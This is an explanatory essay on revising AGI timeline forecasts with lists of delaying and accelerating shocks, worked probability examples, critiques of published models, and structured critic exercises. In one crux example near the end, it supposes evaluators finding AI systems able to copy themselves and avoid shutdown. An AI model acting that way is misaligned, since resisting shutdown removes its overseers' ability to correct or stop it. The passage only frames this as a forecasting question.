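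A factor also differs from a shock. An expert might say that an electricity shortage will block AGI, but if their forecast already assumes the shortage, it cannot delay the date any further. The corresponding shock would be a change in the situation, such as a government decision in 2028 to stop connecting new data centres to the grid. To use the panel's factors in a shock list, a forecaster would have to turn each one into a dated event and check whether their own main story already includes it.

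### Whether equal length is itself a bias

A rule that requires equal numbers of delaying and accelerating events still lets forecasters give each event its own probability. Someone who thinks a state crash programme very unlikely can give it 1%. If critics object that real shocks may be more common in one direction, people who favour the rule can reply that it only affects which events forecasters consider. Without a quota, the list will probably fill up with delays, which are easier to name.

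Recent experience also suggests that forecasters have not looked hard enough for reasons AI might move faster. In the same LEAP wave, panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on April 20. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already past the public's prediction for the end of the year and close to the other two. A single benchmark is weak evidence about AGI, but forecasters who list mostly delays would miss this kind of surprise.

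The case against equal lists is strongest if most shocks really are delays, as in the engineering projects mentioned at the start. Suppose there are twelve possible delaying events and four accelerating ones, each with a 10% chance of moving the date by one year. The expected delay is 1.2 years and the expected gain is 0.4, so the date should move 0.8 years later. If a forecaster lists four of each, they cancel out. The other eight delays belong in the "anything else" row, but if the forecaster allows for only half of what is missing, as the mechanics did, the date moves only 0.4 years later.

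Quotas also encourage padding. Someone with two good accelerating events and a blank third line will write something to fill it, and may then be reluctant to give it a probability near zero. Equal numbers can also suggest equal importance, even when one event matters far more than the rest. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which humanity deliberately delays superintelligence until 2040. For a forecaster who otherwise expects superintelligence in 2030, that entry would add ten years, more than all the other delays in the sample list combined.

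A reasonable compromise is to apply the quota only when people first write alone. After pooling the lists, the organiser can hold an open round in which anyone may add an event to either side without matching it on the other. In the example with twelve delays and four accelerating events, people could then add the other eight delays. The open round will probably favour delays again, but the group should keep the resulting list even if the round adds eight delays and no accelerating events. The group can give an unnecessary entry a low probability, whereas the mechanics' results suggest that people make too little allowance for events that nobody has named.

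## Turning the lists into a revised forecast

Once a group has agreed on its list of shocks, each forecaster has to work out how much the list changes their dates. For a quick first estimate, they can multiply each event's probability by its effect and add up the results for each side. In the sample list above, the delaying events add 0.08 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.5 years, or about seven months. The accelerating events subtract 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 years, or one year. The average date moves about five months earlier, even though the list has three events on each side.

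This sum gives only the change in the average. To find the new chance of arrival within five or ten years, the forecaster has to apply the shocks to every possible arrival date.

### Removing what the forecast already includes

The forecaster first crosses out any event that the baseline already allows for. If the baseline comes from a published model, this means reading the model's assumptions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. One of its models halves the growth of computing power from 2029, on the grounds that companies will struggle to keep raising their investment. A forecaster who adds a year to that model's date because AI spending can't grow this fast forever is counting the same slowdown twice. The group's newer model also allows for a slowdown. In a podcast interview,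 AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that it ties progress to inputs such as computing power, whose growth will slow in a few years if AI hasn't automated much by then.

The same goes for accelerating events, since both models already include AI speeding up AI research.

Allowances for unknown unknowns are the hardest to check. Lifland and Jurkovic's model adds time for difficulties that nobody has named, with a median of 3 months in Jurkovic's version and 5.5 months in Lifland's. Lifland then moved his overall forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Both allowances may be justified, since an unforeseen engineering problem is different from a mistake in a model, but a forecaster who makes both should be able to say which surprises each one covers.

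Some forecasts exclude certain shocks by assumption. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. A forecaster can therefore adjust their model's date for a blockade of Taiwan without double counting, but the new date rests on different assumptions, so it is worth keeping both.

Forecasters shouldn't cross out an event just because it is unlikely. Lifland describes the problem with doing so in the AXRP interview. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. But over three years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so a forecast that assumes the most likely outcome every month would be too uneventful.

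### A worked example

The sample list gives every effect in years, which works for an event like a two-year ban on large training runs. Other effects are easier to state as a change in the rate of progress. A better training method, for example, saves more time when more work remains.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will arrive in 5, 10 or 20 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 11.5 years, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 70%.

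The forecaster then adds a shock that has a 20% chance of happening and would delay AI by five years. A fifth of the probability on each date moves five years later, and the rest stays where it is.

| Arrival without the shock | Probability that stays | Probability that moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24% | 6%, to 10 years |
| 10 years | 32% | 8%, to 15 years |
| 20 years | 24% | 6%, to 25 years |

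The mean rises by 0.2 × 5, or one year, to 12.5. The chance of arrival within ten years is now 24% + 32% + 6%, or 62%.

The next step adds an accelerating shock, which also has a 20% chance, is independent of the delay, and cuts the resulting time by a third. This is the same as work going one and a half times as fast from today. The mean becomes 12.5 × (0.8 + 0.2 × ⅔), or about 11.7 years. The speed-up brings only the 8% of arrivals that the delay had moved to 15 years inside the ten-year limit. A fifth of these now arrive in ten years, which raises the ten-year chance to about 64%.

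| Forecast | Mean | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.5 years | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| With the delaying shock | 12.5 years | 24% | 62% | 94% |
| With both shocks | 11.7 years | 24% | 64% | 95% |

The two shocks are equally likely, but together they make the mean two months later and lower the ten-year chance by six points. Raising the probability of the speed-up to 24% would bring the mean back to 11.5 years, but the ten-year chance would still be only 64%.

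The early end of the forecast changes most in proportion. The chance of arrival within five years falls by a fifth, compared with about a tenth for ten years and a twentieth for twenty. But the chance of arrival within four years rises from zero to almost 5%, because the speed-up can shorten a five-year wait to three years and four months. The mean hardly changes, so reporting it alone would hide these shifts.

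The example has only three possible dates, which makes its probabilities jump. Even if the speed-up were certain, the ten-year chance would be only 70%, since a 20-year wait would still last more than 13 years. A real forecast would also put some probability on years 11 to 14, and a speed-up would bring those arrivals within the ten-year limit. A spreadsheet with one row for each year avoids most of this problem.

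The order of the shocks also affects the forecast. In the example, the speed-up shortens the five-year delay along with everything else. That may be right for a chip shortage, which faster research could help companies work around, but a five-year legal ban lasts five years however fast research goes. Adding the full delay after the speed-up leaves the mean at about 11.7 years, but the ten-year chance is then 62%.

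### Shocks that come together

The example treats the shocks as independent, so there is a 4% chance of both. But one shock can cause another. A war over Taiwan would cut off chip supplies and might also lead the US government to start a crash programme to build AGI. The table keeps each shock's probability at 20% and changes only how often they coincide.

| Chance that both happen | Mean | Within 10 years |
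|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 11.7 years | 62% |
| 4% (independent) | 11.7 years | 64% |
| 12% | 11.5 years | 67% |
| 20% (always together) | 11.4 years | 70% |

Dependence alone can change the ten-year chance by eight percentage points, as much as the delaying shock did. The forecaster can account for it by using one probability for the crash programme if the war happens and another if it doesn't.

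When two delays tend to occur together, the average date doesn't change, but a very late date becomes more likely. Suppose each of two shocks has a 20% chance of adding two years. The average delay is 0.8 years however they are related, but the chance of a four-year delay is 4% if they are independent and 20% if they always coincide. Lifland and Jurkovic think that if one technical obstacle in their model is harder than expected, the others probably will be too, so their simulation draws the sizes of the obstacles with a correlation of 0.7.

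A shock can also be related to the baseline. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that an early date for full coding automation goes with a short wait between that and superintelligence, because both depend on how much ability each unit of computing power and research adds. A breakthrough that makes research more productive could therefore shorten both periods, and a forecaster who applies it only to the period before full coding automation would understate its effect.

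### Shocks that come too late

The example gives the delaying shock the same 20% chance whatever the arrival date, but a war in year eight can't delay AI that arrived in year five. Suppose instead that the shock has a 20% chance of happening at some point in the next ten years, at a steady rate of about 2.2% a year. The chance that it happens before AI arrives is then only 11% if AI would otherwise arrive in five years, compared with 36% if it would otherwise arrive in twenty.

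With these probabilities, the delaying shock lowers the chance of arrival within five years from 30% to 27%, not to 24%. The ten-year chance is still 62%, and the mean is 12.6 years. Ignoring the timing of shocks therefore understates the chance of early arrival.

Timing limits speed-ups as well. The example cuts the whole wait by a third, which assumes the shock happens today. A speed-up that comes after three years shortens only the remaining time. It cuts a five-year wait by eight months, to four years and four months, and a 20-year wait by more than five and a half years, to 14 years and four months.

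### A forecast that multiplied ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, turned a list of obstacles into a forecast by multiplying probabilities. They wrote it for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale. They put the chance of this by 2043 at 0.4%.

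Five of their ten steps are technical or industrial. People must invent the algorithms (60%), find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%), get the cost of running it below $25 an hour (16%), build cheap and capable robots (60%), and produce enough chips and power (46%). These probabilities multiply to about 1.1%. The other five steps each require the world to avoid a derailment.

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Main reason for the estimate |
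|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Governments would react to threats to jobs and national security |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | Early AGI might itself advise slowing down |
| War | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, and AGI could provoke countries that lack it |
| Pandemic | 90% | Better biotechnology would make engineered outbreaks more likely |
| Severe depression | 95% | A 10% chance of a depression, half of which would delay AGI past 2043 |

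The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 38%, which leaves a 62% chance of at least one. Multiplying 1.1% by 38% gives the final forecast of 0.4%. Without the derailments it would still be 1.1%, so the forecast is low mostly because of the technical steps.

In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum post about the paper, a reader objected that probabilities can be multiplied only if the steps are independent, and that cheap AI and mass production of chips, for instance, seem likely to occur together. The reply was that these steps are strongly correlated, but the estimates already allowed for it. Multiplication works for dependent events if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 46% for chips and power was estimated this way, and would have been much lower without that assumption.

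It is less clear whether the derailment figures were properly conditional. One critic pointed out that if the technical steps have only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the cases where they are, they will probably be finished just before the deadline. That would leave little time for a war or pandemic to interfere, so a 62% chance of derailment looked far too high.

The reply was that the derailments don't have to come after the technical steps. The five technical figures are the chances of success if nothing derails progress, and the other five are the chances of avoiding derailment in a world that is otherwise on track. A war in 2030 would therefore count. But some of the reasons in the table, such as a country attacking in response to AGI, assume that AGI already exists. The defence was that an early, expensive AGI would probably exist for quite some time before the transformative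 kind.

The derailment figure depends heavily on the length of that period. At a steady rate, a 62% chance over twenty years is a little under 5% a year. If the dangers begin only when early AGI appears, and that happens five years before the deadline, the chance of derailment falls to about 22%. The final forecast would then be 0.8% instead of 0.4%. The objection is a good one, but the forecast would still be below the 1% in the paper's title.

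The same critic objected more specifically to the 30% chance of derailment by war. That estimate might be reasonable while most advanced chips come from Taiwan, but the earlier steps assume an enormous expansion of chip production, after which Taiwan would probably matter much less. The reply conceded that the estimate might be too high because it relied on where chips are made today. A forecaster using a shock list can make this mistake by copying today's probability of a chip shortage into a scenario in which the industry has already changed.

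Critics also said the forecast left out parallel paths to the same result. The chance that five quantities are all above average is one in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is about one half, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Better software could likewise make up for slow progress in hardware, and AI that was good at research could help design robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of algorithm and many paths. Their 16% for running costs does combine a wide range of software needs with a range of hardware costs. But it is still one of ten factors, and a surprising success in one step can raise the result only as far as the later conditional probabilities allow.

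The forecast also included five derailments but no accelerating shocks. The critic who raised the timing problem proposed adding three: an international race to AGI, scientific breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and an economic boom that increased investment. If each had a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that deadline, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The overall chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would then rise from 0.4% to more than 14%. Even at 1% each, it would rise to about 3%.

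This calculation probably overstates the effect. As the critic acknowledged, if the technical steps are as unlikely as the paper supposes, most worlds miss the deadline by decades, and a boom might not make up that much time. But the reply in the discussion accepted that the forecast had assigned these scenarios no explicit probability, and that including them was reasonable and would produce a much higher number. When a baseline is very low, even unlikely accelerating shocks can matter more than every delay on the list.

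Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves warn that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. With ten steps, the average probability must be about 79% for the product to reach 10%. Making a claim look unlikely by splitting it into many steps is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy, and it isn't limited to people who doubt that AI will come soon. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one character suspects the other of this fallacy for arguing that humanity is unlikely to solve so many AI safety problems on the first try.

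A forecaster revising a whole distribution can avoid one weakness of this method by recording delays in years. A depression that delayed AI by two years would push its arrival past 2043 only if AI had been due in the last two years before that deadline. The paper roughly accounts for this by giving a depression an even chance of causing a long enough delay. With the full distribution, the forecaster can move each date back by two years and count how many move past 2043.

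### Adjusting a model for what it leaves out

The AI Futures Project's forecasters usually adjust their model's dates by judgement rather than by calculating the effect of each shock. The table shows the adjustments to the median for which they gave either the dates before and after or the size of the change. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates to the 2025 forecast.

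| Forecast | Forecaster | Adjustment to the model's median |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | From 2028 to 2030 |
| Superhuman coder, April 2025 | Jurkovic | From 2027 to 2028 |
| Superhuman coder, April 2025 | FutureSearch | From January 2032 to November 2033 |
| Automated coder, December 2025 | Lifland | From late 2030 to mid 2032 |
| Automated coder, December 2025 | Kokotajlo | From 2029 to 2030 |
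| Automated coder, August 2026 | Kokotajlo | One month earlier |

Five of the six adjustments moved the date later by one to two years, and the sixth moved it one month earlier.

FutureSearch's reasons look most like a list of shocks. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz names government intervention, geopolitical trouble such as an invasion of Taiwan, setbacks at the leading companies such as OpenAI losing a lawsuit, and the possibility that companies won't make superhuman coders their top priority. All of these would cause delays. Schwarz says they moved the forecast by about a year, although the two medians are 22 months apart.

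Lifland's reasons are mostly about the model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he attributes the later date to unknown mistakes and to the chance that a shortage of training data will slow AI progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, but added only about 18 months to the median.

Lifland had some evidence that mistakes tend to make a model's dates too early. Within about a month of publishing the 2025 forecast, he made corrections that pushed back the medians of its two models by 18 and 15 months. The largest correction allowed for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a programming error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. But these errors were in the old models, and an error that has been corrected is no longer a reason to adjust the forecast. Lifland partly accepts this,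 since he made a smaller allowance for mistakes in the newer, better-tested model.

Kokotajlo weighed reasons for both earlier and later dates when he made his adjustment in December 2025. He felt that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, and he had private information pointing to earlier dates. But he thought his intuitions were probably wrong where they clashed with the model, and he decided that caution meant a later date. His adjustment changed the median by one year and also widened the forecast in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2026, which was higher than the model's, and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

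New evidence soon moved his forecast further than this adjustment had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median went from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo compared events since April 2025 with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that progress was about 75% as fast as the scenario. At that rate, an automated coder would arrive in mid 2027, so he set his date a month earlier than the model's. He also became slightly more confident because three methods, based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasters would be. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views.

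Lifland again moved his August date later to account for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Halstead lowered the model's probabilities, as described earlier, partly because AI might become more capable without becoming equally trustworthy, which would limit how much coding a company could hand over to it. None of these adjustments covers laws or deliberate pauses, which the group's forecasts now exclude.

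The group's adjustments for the period after coding is automated mostly go the other way. In December, Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%, because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress. He still expected unknown mistakes to point towards slower progress, but thought these factors outweighed them. The adjustments for the periods before and after coding is automated partly offset each other in a forecast for superintelligence, so a forecaster has to include both in the final date.

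Halstead built opposite adjustments into the simulation when forecasting the wait between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts. Faster chip development would make a very long wait unlikely, and hidden bottlenecks would make a very short one unlikely. In each simulated future, he capped the wait at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. He also gave each future a 25% chance of a minimum wait of six months. The caps therefore change only the longer waits and the minimum changes only the shortest ones, whereas adding a year to every date would have delayed every future.

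## Having critics attack a forecast from both sides

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead decided for themselves how far to adjust their model, and people often overlook weak points in their own reasoning. Red-teaming, a military term, means asking others to find those weak points by attacking a plan or forecast. A single critic may push a date only earlier or only later, so a fair attack on a timeline distribution needs two critics, one arguing that it gives too little probability to early arrival and the other that it gives too little to late arrival.

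### Running the two attacks

The forecaster first writes down the forecast's inputs so that the critics have something specific to attack. Suppose the forecaster from the earlier example, who gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2055, bases those figures on two cases.

| Case | Probability of the case | Arrival by the end of 2030, in this case | Arrival after 2055, in this case |
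|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | 80% | 12% | 4% |
| AI needs a new idea | 20% | 2% | 34% |

The early figure is 0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × 2%, or 10%, and the late figure is 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 34%, also 10%.

Both critics get the same documents and the same amount of time, and they write without seeing each other's work. Each must name an input to the forecast, propose a new value and give a reason. An objection like "the late tail is too thin" isn't enough, because the forecaster could add a few percentage points to the tail without changing any belief about AI.

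Say the early critic wants to raise the 12% to 20%, arguing that AI has sped up research more than the forecaster assumed. The late critic wants to raise the chance that AI needs a new idea from 20% to 35%, arguing that earlier approaches to AI stalled after promising starts. On its own, the late critic's change would raise the chance of arrival after 2055 to 14.5% and lower the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 to 8.5%. People arguing only about the late tail might have missed the second effect.

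The forecaster restates each objection until the critic accepts the restatement as fair, then decides what to change and records the decision.

| Critic | Input | Old value | Proposed | Adopted | Forecaster's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Arrival by the end of 2030 if present methods are enough | 12% | 20% | 16% | The best measurement of the speed-up covers only one company |
| Late | AI needs a new idea | 20% | 35% | 25% | Progress has continued despite several supposed obstacles |

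Both critics had a valid point, and the adopted values widen the distribution at both ends. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 rises to 12.5%, and the chance of arrival after 2055 rises to 11.5%.

The log should also include rejected objections and the reasons for rejecting them. A forecaster who always compromises with critics gives them an incentive to propose extreme values. The forecaster should correct plain mistakes, such as programming errors, in full, whether that moves the forecast date earlier or later.

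### Assigned critics and real opponents

An organiser can assign someone to disagree with a forecast or find someone who already does. Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) pools laboratory experiments on assigned disagreement. Participants made a decision after receiving an expert's recommendation. Some also received a devil's advocate's critique of it, and others received a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Decisions were better with the critique than with the recommendation alone, but the comparisons involving a rival plan were less conclusive. So a critic of a timeline can be useful without having a forecast of their own.

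Real disagreement seems to work better still. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which somebody played devil's advocate. The role had three versions, which differed in what the group knew about the role-player's own opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three, even when the group knew the role-player believed the assigned position. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

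These experiments measured the quality of ideas and decisions, and none involved forecasting a date decades away. They are still a good reason to recruit the early critic from people with short timelines and the late critic from people with long ones. If only one kind is available, assigning someone to argue the other side is probably better than leaving that side without a critic, though the two attacks won't be equally strong.

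### Four, thirteen and forty years

The three participants in the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* already disagreed widely, so they needed no assigned roles. Their median forecasts for the automation of remote work were 4 years for Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), 13 years for Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy) and 40 years for Erdil (then at the research group Epoch). Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. They argued in writing for three hours, with Oliver Habryka of LessWrong as host.

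Erdil said his forecast depended most on whether models based on computing power captured most of what mattered. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think they had. If he were sure of that, he would more or less agree with Cotra's forecast. If such models were importantly wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and would expect it much later. Cotra replied that the idea covered many different routes and had served past forecasters best, so it deserved more than even odds. Erdil agreed that this was a reason to give it more weight, but not to go much above 50%, since he could easily be missing something he couldn't name.

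Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed partly about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought it applied to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not to those made by extending a trend. He said nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for the planning fallacy. He could picture the automation happening in 2025, so he had doubled the wait and said 2027. Erdil thought that an allowance for delay should normally multiply the forecast wait, and that adding a fixed few years needed a special reason.

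Cotra also pointed out that it is easy to raise vague doubts about a short forecast. If the question is whether something will take four years or more than four, uncertainty about almost any obstacle favors "more", because a four-year forecast can be too long by four years at most. This is one reason to make the late critic name an input. Otherwise, a list of things that might go wrong could lengthen any short timeline, even a sound one.

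Kokotajlo offered to describe AGI arriving very soon, and suggested that Cotra or Erdil describe 2035 passing without AGI, even though no ban or war had delayed it. Erdil described his median world. In it, companies would keep making training runs larger for another five to ten years, until supply shortages slowed them down. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year in ten. The industry would be valuable, like today's technology industry, but it wouldn't transform the economy.

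Kokotajlo asked what would then take another 30 years: "Why 30 years and not 300? Indeed, why not 3?" Erdil said his median essentially reflected the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition. He gave a one in three chance that the automation would take more than 75 years. Cotra found both men's median worlds plausible, giving a 25% chance to Kokotajlo's or something faster and a 15% chance to Erdil's or something slower.

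Kokotajlo then sketched six stages leading to superintelligent AGI in late 2026, and everyone estimated the probability they would give to AGI by 2027 if events followed the sketch.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model that can use a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
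| 3. A larger model that can play some new games at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions of people treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

An opponent's forecast is of little use until both sides know which event it refers to. When Erdil went from 30% to 95%, he had taken stage five to mean that AI could do almost all the work of running an AI company. If it could automate only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or leave it alone, so the change was not a major concession about research automation. Kokotajlo had written the stages in a hurry, and the others complained that they were vague.

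At the end, the three agreed on a summary of their disagreements, but none announced a new median. The summary included a test that would change some of their timelines. Erdil said that if an AI trained on other kinds of game learned a first-person shooter within about an hour of play, his timelines would become more like Cotra's. Cotra thought extreme progress of this kind would give her timelines like Kokotajlo's, although Kokotajlo didn't consider it essential.

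Events changed their forecasts more. In early 2025 a reviewer judged that AI was progressing much faster than in Erdil's median world. OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024, and if that kept tripling each year as usual, it would earn about $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue rather than the ten in Erdil's median world. The reviewer also expected AI to reach the Olympiad gold medal standard that year, and it did in July. The reviewer thought Kokotajlo's sketch had been somewhat too fast for 2024. Kokotajlo answered that the sketch was a thought experiment, about a year ahead of his median.

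By then Erdil had cut his median from 40 years to 30. Cotra's timelines had also become much shorter, mainly because AI agents were improving at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she still had no agent good enough to book her flights, though she had expected one before agents could do the harder programming tasks. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027. He had run several versions of the exercise since the dialogue, and participants told him that writing out their own median scenario was more valuable than discussing it.

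### An attack on the AI 2027 model

The dialogue was mostly about broad assumptions, but in June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal criticized the equations and code of the timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Much of the argument was about one curve. The model used METR's time horizons, which measure the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.65. Added together, infinitely many doublings take

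4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. Titotal objected that an AI able to do only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one able to do 15 minutes, and that the forecasters had given little reason to choose this curve.

Lifland agreed that the published argument was underdeveloped but defended the curve's general shape. The horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that could complete every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubled at a steady pace would never become infinite. He also argued that someone who can manage a thousand-year project needs few new skills for a two-thousand-year one, so later doublings should be easier. The original model had given faster-than-exponential growth a 45% chance. Although the critique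 had called the model too aggressive, the group decided after more thought that 45% was too low, which made their view on this input more aggressive.

Titotal had more success by running the model backwards. The backwards run implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the forecasters themselves believed, largely because of the nine-month programming error mentioned earlier. The group admitted that it hadn't checked how well the model reproduced past time horizons before publishing it. This test takes little effort, and any forecaster with a numerical model can run it before critics do.

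Titotal also questioned the width of the forecast. Titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same past time horizons. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only a few months. Titotal then drew six curves for six stories about AI progress, without endorsing any of them, and the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from within about a year to never. This part of the critique, which the AI Futures Project liked, challenges both tails of the forecast, since some of the stories were faster than the forecasters' own and others much slower.

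The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting all the problems they had found, and a few smaller ones the group had noticed itself, moved Lifland's median in the simpler of its two models from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which the group still considered high enough to keep its main claim that 2027 was a serious possibility.

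Titotal and Lifland never settled whether such a model should guide decisions. Titotal thought people shouldn't base life choices on a model with so little evidence behind it, and declined to offer a replacement. Lifland replied that some choices assume a forecast even if nobody states one. Someone who spends years at law school and ignores AI is implicitly assuming that it will arrive late. That is a fair defence of forecasting, but it doesn't show that a complicated model will forecast better than a simple trend.

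Lifland later wrote that none of the people who reviewed the model before publication had raised titotal's criticisms. The group had mainly asked outside forecasters to estimate the inputs and had not specifically asked about the model's structure. An organiser who wants critics to check the structure should ask them to, and give at least one of them the code.

Correcting a forecast can also make its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project mentions an earlier model by Tom Davidson, in which correcting some important inputs would move the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo found that a forecast by Ted Sanders, co-author of the ten-step forecast described earlier, assumed transformative AI would need 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing power to run as GPT-4, which he thought was far too much. A critic who looks only for reasons to delay a date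 would probably miss mistakes like these.

Correcting mistakes can also make a forecast less accurate. If the group's November 2026 forecasts are right, the faulty August 2027 date for a superhuman coder was closer to the truth than the corrected one. The mistakes were still worth fixing, since a forecaster can't count on errors cancelling out.

The revision log would also give journalists a list of old dates, new dates and reasons to check. News articles about the AI Futures Project's changing dates contained substantial errors, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

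### Eight weeks of argument about risk

The largest of these three cases was about AI risk, with timelines as one source of disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute held it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the XPT, its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

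The institute recruited 22 people. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two specialists, thought this very unlikely. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

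| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptical group's rose by a fifth, but the concerned median was still more than 160 times the sceptical one. Because of that gap, nearly all the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason they changed their forecasts. The project had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was due to eight weeks of AI news.

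The groups were also asked to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk. The institute measured how much each crux would narrow two people's disagreement. Suppose, for example, that a concerned forecaster gives a 40% chance that an evaluator will find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, while a sceptic gives 10%.

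| | Concerned forecaster's risk | Sceptic's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 points |
| If the evaluator finds this | 34% | 0.55% | 33.5 points |
| If it doesn't | 19% | 0.05% | 19.0 points |

Using the average of the two forecasters' probabilities, 25%, gives an expected gap in 2030 of 0.25 × 33.5 + 0.75 × 19.0, or about 22.6 points. On average, then, the question would narrow the gap by about 2.3 points, or 9%. But the gap would widen if the evaluator found the dangerous abilities, because the concerned forecaster's estimate of the risk would rise by more points than the sceptic's.

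The calculation also shows that a question can be expected to bring two forecasters closer together only if they disagree about its answer. By conservation of expected evidence, neither person's forecast should change on average. If both give the finding the same probability, the average difference between their forecasts stays the same too, so the expected gap cannot be smaller than today's. An organiser looking for a crux between an early and a late critic should therefore choose an event in the next year to which they give very different probabilities.

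One of the best cruxes in the real project was whether an evaluator such as METR would find dangerous abilities like these. It would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. The Forecasting Research Institute's published code and data, *adversarial-collab*, include each participant's conditional forecasts on the cruxes, so others can check the calculations. Rosenberg and colleagues note that large disagreements may rarely have a single strong crux, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

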